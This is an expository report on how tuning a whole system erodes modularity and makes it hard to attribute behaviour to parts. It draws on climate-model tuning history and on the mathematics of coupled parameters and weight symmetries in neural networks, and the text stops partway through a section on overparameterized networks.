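# Whole-system parameter tuning and the attribution of behaviour to components in learned systems

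## Modules, parameters and fitting to the whole

Whole-system tuning means adjusting the numbers inside a system by their effect on the performance of the complete system, without a separate standard for each part. Scientists do some of this when they fit a climate simulation to the observed climate. Developers of neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, rely on it almost entirely. The older engineering practice is to divide a machine into parts, get each part right by itself, and then assemble them. The difference matters when someone wants to attribute a behaviour to a particular part or check a system by checking its parts.

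### The two watchmakers

The classic argument for building in parts is Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Their watches have about a thousand parts each. Tempus assembles his piece by piece, and if he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls apart. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of about ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch. When the telephone interrupts him, he loses only the unit he is working on. Both men make fine watches, but Hora prospers and Tempus loses his shop.

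In Simon's calculation, p is the chance that the telephone rings while a watchmaker adds one part. Tempus completes a whole watch undisturbed with probability (1 − p)^1000, and Hora completes one unit with probability (1 − p)^10. At p = 0.01, Tempus finishes about 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora finishes about nine units in ten. Simon concluded that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. This figure is rough, because Simon counted five parts per attempt for Hora, although most of Hora's attempts run to the full ten. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about two thousand. The difference matters little, since Simon did not take the number seriously when he applied the story to biology. He argued that complex things form far faster when they can be built from stable intermediate forms, and he thought this explained why so many complex things in nature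 consist of parts within parts.

Such systems are also what Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After some days, the temperature is even throughout the building. In a table of the heat flow rates between all pairs of cubicles, arranged by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small bound ε.

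In the short run, each room in the building behaves almost as if the others were not there. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only in the aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough and nobody needs to track individual cubicles. This makes it possible to understand a large system one piece at a time. But the property comes in degrees, depending on how small an ε one requires, and Simon noted that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems have it, though he believed that nature favours those few. He also allowed that a complex system without such structure might largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because an analyst would have to trace the interactions of all its elementary parts.

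### What a module is good for

Software engineers worked out the benefits of subassemblies in detail. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, started from a textbook account of modular programming. In that account, programmers define each module's inputs and outputs before writing it, test it independently of the others, and can trace faults in the finished system to a particular module. Parnas added that they should be able to change one module drastically without changing the others.

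Parnas's worked example is a small indexing program that produces every version of each line of text that results from moving words from the front to the back, then prints all the versions in alphabetical order. He divided it into modules in two ways. The first division follows the order of processing, with modules that read, shift, alphabetize and print. In the second, each module hides one design decision from the rest, such as how the computer stores the lines in memory. If programmers want to change the storage format, they must alter every module in the first division, because every module relies on that format, but only one in the second.

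Parnas also remarked that the two programs might be identical once assembled. The plans would still differ in who was responsible for what and in the assumptions built into each part about the others. A module in his sense is "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". A list of a program's subprograms is therefore not enough to tell whether the program is modular. One also has to know what each part is supposed to do and how much of the rest depends on how it does it.

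Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no universally agreed definition of modularity. They listed a range of properties that different fields attach to the word, including autonomy, specialization, reusability and replaceability. In this report, a *component* is any part of a system that one chooses to single out, and a *module* is a component that people can specify, test and replace largely independently of the rest. Calling a component a module is therefore a claim that could be false. One of Hora's subassemblies is a module, while the left half of one of Tempus's watches, or the set of every third cogwheel in it, is only a component.

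### How a system comes to fit

A *parameter* is a number in a system that the builder leaves open and sets later based on results. For example, a program might predict taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a parameter w. To choose w, the builder needs a *loss function*, a formula that turns the program's errors into a single number, where lower is better. If a 2-kilometre trip cost 6 euros, the program predicts 2w, and a common loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)².

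*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. One computes the slope of the loss at the present value of w and moves w a little way downhill. At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so the loss falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76; the next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07; and so on towards w = 3, where the prediction is exact. With many parameters the rule is the same for each of them:

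θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · ∂L/∂θᵢ

Here θᵢ is any one parameter, η is the step size, L is the loss, and ∂L/∂θᵢ is the slope of the loss when only θᵢ changes. In practice, the training program usually estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at a time. The formula uses a single loss for the entire system, with no separate loss for any part.

A *neural network* is a system with very many such parameters. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds the results, usually applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the outcome on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes of the network. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. Language models also have attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another,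 and a residual stream, which is a running total to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers take their input. Any of these can serve as a component, and training sets the weights in all of them together.

Another of Simon's examples shows how unusual this is. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so opening it by blind trial takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred, because each dial can be set separately. The click provides a standard of correctness for each part. Training a network provides only a score for the whole, so a blind search for good parameters would be practically impossible. Gradient descent succeeds because the gradient gives the direction in which to change every parameter to improve the score. That direction is valid only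 for the current values of the other parameters and may reverse when they change, and it never establishes that any single parameter is correct.

Simon's watchmaker argument doesn't carry over to ordinary training either. Hora's modular method works better because phone calls interrupt the work and unfinished assemblies fall apart. In ordinary training, all the parts are in place from the first step, and a developer can save a half-trained network and resume later. The pressure that Simon thought would make modules common is therefore missing. Trained networks may still be modular, but it would have to be for a different reason.

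### Two senses of modularity, and a layer that is not a module

Researchers look for two kinds of modularity in networks. *Structural modularity* means that connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them, similar to the blocks along the diagonal of Simon's table. Researchers can measure it from the weights. *Functional modularity* means that separate parts carry out separate functions, so damaging one part impairs one function and spares the others.

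Experimenters usually do the damage by *ablation*, which means removing a component, or fixing its output at zero or at its average value, and observing how the whole system's behaviour changes. Recording which neurons are active gives weaker evidence, because two functions may excite different neurons and still both depend on some third component. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) likewise requires separable machinery for functional modularity, and tests for it with ablation. The choice of component also matters. The same paper notes that brain researchers have failed to find a reliable separation between grammar and meaning at the level of voxels, the small cubes into which a brain scan divides the tissue, and that the two may or may not separate at some other level of description.

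Structure is not a reliable guide to function in neural networks. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) calls the relationship between the two unclear, and Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that only extreme structural modularity gave rise to functional modularity. Part of the difficulty is that functions can depend on each other. In a cluttered scene, for example, knowing what an object is helps with finding where it is, and vice versa, so a network that kept the two functions strictly separate would discard useful information.

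Whether a layer counts as a module depends on the definition. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, writes that deep networks are inherently modular because they consist of stacked layers. This is right in the sense that programmers write each layer as a separate piece of code, with a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Any layered network also meets Salatiello's formal definition, which counts a model as modular if it can be written as a combination of submodels, including a chain in which one submodel feeds the next. But in the simplest kind of layered network, the neurons of one layer have no connections with each other and connect to every neuron of the next layer, which is the reverse of structural modularity. A layer also need not be a module in the functional sense, and a very small network is enough to show this.

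Two networks, A and B, each take two numbers and return their sum and difference. Each has two layers of two neurons, and for simplicity the neurons only multiply and add. In A, the first layer computes the sum and difference, and the second passes them on unchanged. In B, the first layer passes the two inputs on unchanged, and the second computes their sum and difference. The networks have the same code and differ only in their weights. Given 5 and 3, both return 8 and 2, and both have zero loss on every input.

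| What the experimenter does (inputs 5 and 3) | Network A returns | Network B returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Sets the first neuron of layer one to zero | 0 and 2 | 3 and −3 |
| Sets all of layer one to zero | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Puts in layer one from the other network | 5 and 3 | 10 and 6 |

Removing the first layer destroys both functions in both networks, so the layer does not serve only one of them. Replacing it with the first layer of an equally perfect network gives wrong answers, even though the replacement has the right number of inputs and outputs and the code runs without errors, so the layer is not replaceable either. The first layer of A also cannot be judged correct by itself, because it is correct for a second layer that passes its input on but wrong for one that adds and subtracts. A programmer could require in advance that the first layer deliver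 the sum and the difference, which would give it a specification in Parnas's sense, but training on the loss sets no such requirement.

Network A is modular, but at a different level, that of individual neurons. Its first neuron carries the sum and its second carries the difference, and zeroing either one leaves the other's answer intact. The neurons in network B's first layer are not divided this way. So "this neuron computes the sum" is true of the first neuron in A but not in B, and the loss cannot be used to tell the networks apart because it is zero for both.

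### The question

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasts neural networks with cars, which engineers can design, assess and repair from the specifications of their components. People design the algorithms that train neural networks, but the networks themselves "are not designed directly" and cannot easily be divided into identifiable parts. For this reason, according to OpenAI, one cannot reason about AI safety in the way one reasons about car safety. When developers cannot replace a faulty part, they have to train the whole network again or train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

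Networks, unlike cars, never had a parts list, but the same difficulty arises in systems that began with one. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argued that tuning erodes modules even in scientific simulations that were built from them. People still make statements about the parts of networks and simulations, and some of those statements survive testing, as the one about the first neuron of network A would. What can one say about a part, and on what evidence, if only the total is scored during training?

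## How tuning eroded modules in scientific simulations

Programmers build a climate simulation from separate modules for the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land, each containing smaller submodels for particular processes. The large-scale motion of the air follows physical equations that climate scientists broadly agree on. Lenhard argues that such a simulation nevertheless loses its modularity as scientists make it work, and he attributes this to the method of simulation itself, not to careless programmers. In his 2016 draft, he wrote that modularity degenerates. In the version published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2018, he wrote more cautiously that it "tends to degenerate".

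### Parameters that only the whole can judge

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells, but clouds depend on processes at scales from molecules to many kilometres. Even if scientists knew every law involved, limits on computing would prevent the model from simulating these processes directly. Modellers instead write a *parameterization*, a simplified submodel that estimates the combined effect of the small-scale processes on each cell. A cloud parameterization typically has more than two dozen parameters, most of which have no clear physical meaning.

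In Lenhard's simplified example, one parameter controls how much moisture the air takes up. Modellers set it by running the entire model and checking results such as average cloud cover in the tropics or rainfall in some region, rather than by measuring moisture uptake. Sometimes they have no alternative. *Impact of parametric uncertainties on the present-day climate* gives the example of the rates at which rain and snow form, which strongly affect the climate but cannot be observed. Modellers adjust the parameters for these processes until the energy reaching the planet balances the energy leaving it.

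When modellers adjust one parameter, they hold the others fixed. The value they choose therefore suits the rest of the model as it was at the time, much as a slope in gradient descent is valid only for the current values of the other parameters. Optimizing parameters together takes so much computation that modellers can do it for only a small subset.

Every simulation has programming errors, rough approximations and gaps in knowledge. A modeller who looks only at the overall result cannot tell a correct parameter value from one that offsets a mistake elsewhere in the model. Tuning therefore tends to produce *compensating errors*, which are errors in different parts that cancel in the output, so correcting one of them makes the overall result worse. Lenhard credits this observation to *Tuning the climate of a global model*, a 2012 paper by Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues.

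Lenhard concludes from these premises that a parameterization has a definite role only inside its host model. If modellers moved a tuned cloud scheme into another model, its parameter values would no longer offset the surrounding errors, because those errors would be different. This claim is stronger than the familiar one that parts may behave unexpectedly when engineers connect them. Engineers can at least test such parts separately first, whereas modellers never compare the tuned parameterization on its own with observations.

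This matters more for some results than for others. *Impact of parametric uncertainties on the present-day climate* also reports estimates of the cooling effect of human-made aerosols (fine particles in the air) from simulations in which researchers varied important cloud parameters. The average was −1.00 watts per square metre over all the simulations and −1.02 over only those with a nearly balanced energy budget, so tuning for balance made almost no difference to the estimate, at least in that model.

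Lenhard sees the same problem outside climate science, in density functional theory, a method from the 1960s for calculating the properties of molecules and solids. Versions with few parameters worked for simple crystals but were too inaccurate for chemistry. Chemists took up the method around 1990, once they had versions with many adjustable parameters. Those parameters make it hard, perhaps impossible, to work out why the predictions succeed.

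### A correction that doubled the warming

Scientists usually tune a climate model mainly to keep its average temperature realistic, because otherwise the simulated climate drifts away from the observed one. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes a less routine case at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, involving *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The sensitivity of the institute's older model was about 3.5 °C, and the 2012 tuning paper had found that the usual tuning parameters barely affected it.

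After the institute had used that model in an international comparison, its scientists found programming errors in the submodels for convection, clouds and turbulence. They corrected the errors and finished the new atmosphere model in October 2013. They soon found that its climate sensitivity had doubled, to about 7 K. Low clouds over the tropics, which reflect sunlight, disappeared rapidly as the simulated climate warmed, and their loss caused further warming. In the old model, the errors had helped keep the sensitivity at a plausible value.

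The team needed a quick way to measure the effect of each further change. The standard method is to quadruple carbon dioxide abruptly and run the full model for 150 simulated years, after a start-up phase that can take months of real time. The team instead ran only the atmosphere, once with ordinary sea surface temperatures and once with the sea 4 K warmer, and calculated

λ ≈ ΔN / ΔT

where ΔT is the warming and ΔN is the resulting change in the planet's net energy intake. A warmer planet normally loses more energy to space. The weaker this response, the further the planet has to warm before its energy budget balances again. On the assumption that relative changes in λ carry over to the full model, the team estimated

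new sensitivity ≈ 3.5 K × (old λ / new λ)

In the corrected model λ was about half its old size, which gives 7 K. Both runs fitted into a single night.

The team did not consider undoing the corrections. They set a target sensitivity of about 3 K, mainly so that the model would reproduce the warming observed since the nineteenth century, and looked for other parameters to change. The most effective was the rate at which rising air in shallow clouds mixes with the air around it. With much stronger mixing, clouds formed at more heights, and warming removed fewer of them overall. Other changes later pushed the sensitivity back up to nearly 5 K. The team identified the parameters responsible, but the next version had too little rain on tropical land and sea ice that was too thin, problems that earlier cloud adjustments had dealt with. They eventually found another influential cloud setting and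 a workable compromise, with a sensitivity of about 2.8 K.

This history fits Lenhard's account closely. Correcting real mistakes made the whole model worse, and the modellers compensated by changing something else. Mauritsen and Roeckner did not constrain the model's individual feedbacks, so these may differ from independent estimates. They also found that one humidity parameter was almost the only way to increase rain over tropical land, and they did not know how it worked.

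The same history shows that modellers can learn a good deal about the parts. The team could explain the physical steps by which the mixing rate in shallow clouds changed the sensitivity, and they could adjust that rate without harming other aspects of the model. It was easier to treat separately than the humidity settings, where lowering the sensitivity made the model worse elsewhere.

Sufficiently detailed tests of the whole system can also expose some compensating errors. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a much simpler model to work out what would have happened if they had kept the 7 K sensitivity and offset it with stronger aerosol cooling. Raising that cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre gave roughly the right warming over the whole period, so checking only the total would not have exposed the errors. But the simulated temperatures were too low from the 1960s to the early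 2000s, because aerosol cooling grew little after the 1970s while greenhouse warming continued.

### Kludges and entrenchment

Lenhard's second argument concerns how people write software. A *kludge* is a local fix that makes the whole work but has no justification in terms of the part it changes. Lenhard found one in a laboratory where chemical engineers simulate absorption columns, large steel structures in which reactions take place under controlled conditions. The engineers build their simulation partly from existing modules, including a proprietary package whose code they cannot see. People in the field know this code is poor. To get the expected results in known cases, the engineers modify their own code to compensate for the package's programming errors and badly maintained interfaces.

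No theory of absorption supports those modifications. If the vendor corrected the package, some of them would presumably become errors. Lenhard expects the same thing to happen when hurricane researchers take an atmospheric model from a modelling centre without knowing exactly how its developers tuned it. They then build measures into their hurricane modules to balance out the model's unwanted behaviour.

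The argument from kludges is less general than the argument from tuning. Lenhard concedes that programmers could in principle keep their code clean by continually restructuring it, and he attributes most kludges to short deadlines and to repairs taking less work than replacements. Better engineering would therefore remove many kludges, but simulations would still need tuning, because adjustable parameters let them make predictions where theory alone cannot.

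Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, had already drawn a severe conclusion from such practices. O'Loughlin, in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023), sets out their reasons before criticizing them. The submodels of a climate model influence each other throughout a run, so the output comes from their continuing interaction rather than from combining their finished results. Developers also build and test each new submodel inside the existing model, which ties it to earlier choices. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity". As other parts come to depend on an early part, even if it is a kludge, it becomes harder to change. They borrow the philosopher William Wimsatt's term for this, *generative entrenchment*.

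Lenhard and Winsberg argue that, as a result, modellers lack *analytic understanding*, the ability to identify how far each submodel contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. In their abstract, they call such understanding "either extremely difficult or even impossible". Which of the two it is matters a great deal for the dispute that followed. Lenhard and Winsberg also expected different climate models to keep producing different forecasts indefinitely.

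### What tests of the whole can confirm

Philosophers of science have long called a version of this problem *holism*, meaning that tests bear on a system as a whole and their results cannot be assigned to single parts. When an astronomer's prediction fails, the theory may be wrong or the telescope may be faulty, and the failure alone does not show which. Lenhard argues that tuning creates the same difficulty inside a simulation, where engineers had hoped to avoid it by testing one module at a time.

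Engineers divide the testing of simulations into two tasks. *Verification* checks that the program correctly implements the model its developers had in mind, and *validation* checks that this model represents the real system accurately enough for its intended use. The standard guidelines also separate a model's form (its equations) from its parameters, and prescribe different checks for different types of parameter.

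Lenhard objects that adjustable parameters do not fit this scheme. A cloud parameterization makes no predictions until its parameters have values, so modellers cannot judge beforehand whether it is adequate. Once they have tuned it, any success is due to the equations and the values together. They therefore cannot first establish that the model is right internally and then ask whether it is the right model for the climate, and they have to rely mostly on tests of overall performance.

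He does not claim that verification becomes impossible, and the Hamburg case shows that some properties can still be checked. Some of the programming errors affected the conservation of energy. A submodel that creates or destroys energy is wrong whatever the other submodels do, and a programmer can establish this without asking whether the correction improves the simulated climate. In this case, the correction made the simulated climate worse. The model's overall results had also been good enough for the institute to use it in an international comparison with the errors still in it. Checking a part for properties such as energy conservation can therefore reveal errors that overall performance conceals, but many cloud parameters have no comparable requirement to meet.

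### Whether modellers can find the faulty part

Lenhard and Winsberg supported their pessimism with the record of climate model comparison projects. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, 31 groups ran their models with the same observed sea temperatures. One aim was to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to its submodels. A review of the project in the late 1990s reported that some errors remained unexplained, and later projects postponed or dropped this aim.

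O'Loughlin replies that these projects are poor evidence about any single model. The participating models differed from each other in dozens of unsystematic ways, and knowledge of how each one worked was spread across many people and institutions. Even if every team had understood its own model completely, a comparison of the models would have been hard to interpret. He also notes that Lenhard and Winsberg admit scientists did track down some of the errors, which contradicts the claim that nobody can.

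His main evidence consists of successful diagnoses. In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 atmosphere models and calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry for each model's energy flows to balance. In some models, the oceans would have had to carry heat north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The researchers suspected that the models' cloud effects were causing the error. When they replaced these with values derived from observations, the calculated heat flow was in the right direction. This is good evidence that the cloud effects were at fault, because the researchers predicted what the replacement would do and the replacement values did not come from tuning. It does not identify the faulty parameter in any particular model.

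Another of O'Loughlin's examples, Sengupta and Boyle (1997), is less favourable to him. It compared four models developed from the same original code. Three of them shared a parameterization of convection but did not make similar errors, apparently because differences in how the models treated land and radiation mattered more. O'Loughlin counts this as a diagnosis, since it points to specific parts. But it also supports Lenhard, because knowing a model's convection scheme was not enough to predict its errors.

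The most thorough attempts at diagnosis concern models with unusually high climate sensitivity. RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, reported that one group of models in the latest international comparison had sensitivities well above the accepted range of roughly 2 to 4.5 °C. It cited work by Zelinka and colleagues that traced much of the excess to clouds over the Southern Ocean. Some of these models were also more realistic than their predecessors in other respects, which is consistent with the older models having contained compensating errors but does not prove that they did.

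Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States found that their model became too warm when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the parts that produce clouds were the main cause. O'Loughlin mentions that L. A. Castillo Brache used this episode to argue against Lenhard and Winsberg in a 2022 conference talk about repairing high-sensitivity models. The repair strategy is to change only one scheme, run the model again and record the difference.

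*Is the High ECS in CESM2 Degrading Transient Climate Change Projections* (Duffy, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) refers to the later discovery of a mistake in CESM2's cloud scheme, an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles. Some simulations indicate that this limit may account for part of the model's high sensitivity. The earlier search had therefore been in the right area, but how much of the excess warming the limit explains is still uncertain.

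These cases refute the strongest version of the thesis, that modellers can never trace an error to a part. They do not refute the narrower claim that a model's output alone cannot show which part is at fault. Piecemeal tests show how the output changes when modellers change a given part of a given model. If a new cloud scheme lowers the sensitivity, the old scheme may have been at fault, or the new one may be offsetting a fault elsewhere. Modellers cannot tell which by rerunning the model and checking the sensitivity again. They need a standard that applies to the part itself, such as energy conservation, an observation of real clouds, or a physical reason why a limit on ice particles is inappropriate.

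Even a successful diagnosis usually doesn't show how much each component contributed to an error. O'Loughlin considers the objection that a cloud scheme might be wholly or only half responsible for an error. He replies that if this defeats every diagnosis, no evidence from practice could ever count against holism. He is right that science can do without knowing exactly how much each component contributed. But Lenhard and Winsberg defined analytic understanding as knowing the extent of each submodel's contribution, and most of his examples don't meet that definition.

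Lenhard later moved closer to his critics. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (2020), written with Gramelsberger and Parker, he still holds that modularity tends to erode in large simulations, but he grants that modellers who work with a model for a long time acquire a "pragmatic" understanding, a sense of which adjustments produce which behaviour. O'Loughlin also thinks modellers have tacit working knowledge, and proposes that they write more of it down in a catalogue of known errors, their sources and how people detected them.

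### What carries over to neural networks

Lenhard's premises about tuning apply even more fully to neural networks than to simulations. Climate modellers adjust some parameters according to how the whole model behaves and take much of the rest from physics, whereas training sets every weight in an ordinary network according to how well the whole network scores.

His word "erosion", however, fits only the simulations, because they were built with modules. Even after heavy tuning, a cloud scheme is supposed to represent clouds, so scientists can compare it with real ones. The developers of a neural network usually specify its layers and connections, but not what any neuron should represent. Any modules in a trained network must have formed during training, and researchers have to find out what a part does before they can ask whether it works correctly.

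## Why gradient training makes parameters depend on one another

Gradient descent optimizes a single score for the whole system, so it can reach a perfect score even when the individual parts are wrong. This can happen in a system with only two parameters.

### A correct total from two wrong parts

Suppose a programmer builds a system from two modules. Module A should output 3, module B should output 5, and the system returns their sum, which should be 8. Each module has a single parameter, which is simply its output, so A returns a and B returns b. The programmer knows what each module is for, but the training program scores only the total, with the loss

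L = (a + b − 8)² / 2

The slope of this loss is a + b − 8 with respect to both a and b, so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both parameters, and the difference a − b never changes. The numbers 3 and 5 do not appear in the slope. Starting from a = 4 and b = 0 with a step size of 0.25, training goes as follows.

| | a | b | Total | Loss | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
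| Start | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | +1 | −5 |
| Step 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | +2 | −4 |
| Step 2 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.5 | +2.5 | −3.5 |
| Step 3 | 5.75 | 1.75 | 7.5 | 0.125 | +2.75 | −3.25 |
| Limit | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 | +3 | −3 |

The total is correct, but only because of compensating errors: A is 3 too high and B is 3 too low. Training also moved module A from 1 away from its correct value to 3 away, because the total was too low and raising a increased it as much as raising b did.

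The final values of a and b depend only on their starting difference. If a − b = d at the start, training ends at a = 4 + d/2 and b = 4 − d/2. It reaches the intended 3 and 5 only if b starts exactly 2 above a, and nothing in the loss favours that starting point.

If someone inspects module A, notices the mistake and sets a to 3, the total falls to 5 and the loss rises from 0 to 4.5. The correct repair to one module has made the whole system's output worse, much as happened when the Hamburg climate modellers corrected their cloud code. If training then resumes on both parameters, it ends at a = 4.5 and b = 3.5, which undoes half of the repair. If training instead holds a at 3 and adjusts only b, then b goes to 5 and both modules are right. A standard for one module is enough to fix the other in a system of two, but a system of ten modules with one total would need nine such standards.

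### The same example in second derivatives

The *Hessian* is the table of second derivatives of the loss. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes when another parameter changes. In this example every entry is 1:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 |

The off-diagonal entries represent the coupling. Raising b by 1 raises the slope for a by 1. If the training program scored each module separately, with the loss (a − 3)²/2 + (b − 5)²/2, those two entries would be 0 and training could set each parameter independently.

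The eigenvectors of the Hessian are combinations of parameters that affect the loss independently of each other, at least near the optimum, and each eigenvalue gives the strength of that combination's effect. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, compare the eigenvalues to the stiffness of springs that hold the parameters at their best setting. Here, raising a and b together has the eigenvalue 2, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount has the eigenvalue 0, so the data constrain the sum of a and b but not their difference.

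More varied data can remove this freedom. Suppose module A multiplies an input x₁ by a, module B multiplies an input x₂ by b, and the correct total is 3x₁ + 5x₂. If each input has an average square of 1 and the average of x₁x₂ is ρ, the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. When the two inputs are always equal, ρ is 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, as before. When they vary independently, ρ is 0, both eigenvalues are 1, and training reaches a = 3 and b = 5 without scoring the modules separately.

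Real data usually fall between these extremes. At ρ = 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. Errors of +3 and −3 add only 0.09 to the loss, while errors of +3 and +3 add almost 18. Training would eventually remove the compensating errors, but about 200 times more slowly than it corrects the sum. Whether whole-system tuning leaves such errors behind therefore depends on the data as well as the method.

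### How one layer's weights enter another's gradient

The two modules above work side by side. In a neural network one layer feeds the next, which couples their weights more tightly. The smallest case has one neuron in each of two layers. The first multiplies the input x by u, the second multiplies the result by v, and the output is vux. If the correct output is t, the loss is (vux − t)²/2. The chain rule of calculus gives the slope for each weight as a product of all the effects between that weight and the loss:

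∂L/∂u = (vux − t) · v · x

∂L/∂v = (vux − t) · u · x

The slope for u contains v twice, once inside the output error and once as a separate factor. If x = 1, t = 6, u = 1 and v = 2, the output is 2 and the slope for u is −8, so training raises u. If v is −2 instead, the output is −2 and the slope is +16, so training lowers u. If v is 0, the slope is zero and u does not move. The task and the value of u are the same in all three cases, so the right direction for u depends on v.

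Larger networks add further dependences. Many networks use the *ReLU* function, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With several ReLU neurons side by side, the slope for the incoming weight uⱼ of neuron j is

∂L/∂uⱼ = (output − t) · vⱼ · gⱼ · x

where vⱼ is the neuron's outgoing weight and gⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active on this input and 0 if it is not. The output depends on every neuron in the layer, so all their weights affect the slope for uⱼ. In a deeper network, a sum over all the paths from the neuron to the output takes the place of vⱼ, and each path contributes a product of later weights. The activity that earlier layers produce takes the place of x. The slope for one weight thus generally depends on weights before it, after it and beside it.

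The counterpart of the fixed difference a − b is u² − v², which stays constant if training takes very small steps. This is because the slope for u multiplied by u equals the slope for v multiplied by v. If u starts at 1 and v at 2, training ends near u = 2.16 and v = 2.77. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The product is 6 in both cases, but the individual weights still depend on where they started.

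*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) states that in ReLU networks without biases, the difference between the summed squares of the weights in two adjacent layers stays constant under gradient flow. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows that in purely linear networks, each hidden layer has a matrix of such conserved quantities. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that linear and shallow ReLU networks have no independent conserved quantities beyond those already known.

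These results all assume infinitely small steps. With an ordinary step size η and an output error e, each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − (ηex)², so the trace of the starting point slowly fades. Penalizing large weights, a common practice, also makes it fade.

### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Doubling u and halving v leaves the output vux the same for every x. A change like this is called a *symmetry* of the network. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows, for the networks it covers, how a symmetry of the loss leads to a conserved quantity during training. Symmetries also limit what a researcher can learn from a single weight. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of common architectures.

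The simplest change that preserves a network's function is to exchange two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts at least n₁! × n₂! × … such rearrangements for a network whose hidden layers have n₁, n₂ and so on neurons. A single layer of ten neurons allows 3,628,800. The weight between neuron 7 and neuron 12 in one network therefore need not correspond to the weight at that position in another, even if the two networks compute the same function. Comparing the networks position by position can pair unrelated weights. Claims about what a particular neuron does in a particular network are unaffected, because a neuron keeps all its weights when it changes places.

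Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 can become 200 and 0.03. A large weight is therefore not necessarily important, and only the product along the path, here 6, is fixed. This rescaling preserves the sign of each weight because the multiplier is positive. In networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged, so even the sign of a single weight is arbitrary.

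The freedom is greatest where two layers follow each other with no nonlinear function in between. If W₁ and W₂ are their tables of weights and g is any invertible matrix, then

W₂W₁ = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)

One can change the basis in which the first layer writes its results, as long as the second layer reads them in the new basis. Networks A and B from the earlier example, which both return the sum and the difference of two numbers, differ by such a change. Individual weights and neuron activities in a linear stretch can therefore take almost any value. Current language models also contain linear stretches. In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine which positions in a text to connect, and Zhao and colleagues note that a change of basis in one cancels against a matching change in the other. The matrices that determine what the head passes on have the same freedom. A researcher can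 therefore interpret the product of two such matrices, but not a single entry in either.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues cites proofs from the 1990s that, under certain conditions, tanh networks computing the same function must have the same weights, apart from rearranged neurons and reversed signs. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. For instance, many changes to the weights of a neuron that never activates leave the output unchanged. In experiments the survey describes, hidden symmetries became rarer as networks grew wider and more common as they grew deeper. All these results assume that two networks agree on every possible input, but training compares outputs on only a finite set of examples, so more sets of weights can fit.

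Extra neurons add another kind of freedom. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for networks with one hidden layer. A wide network can contain a *zero group*, a set of neurons whose contributions to the output cancel. For example, two neurons may have identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of +5 and −5. Both respond strongly to inputs, but together they contribute nothing to the output. Removing only one of them therefore changes the output.

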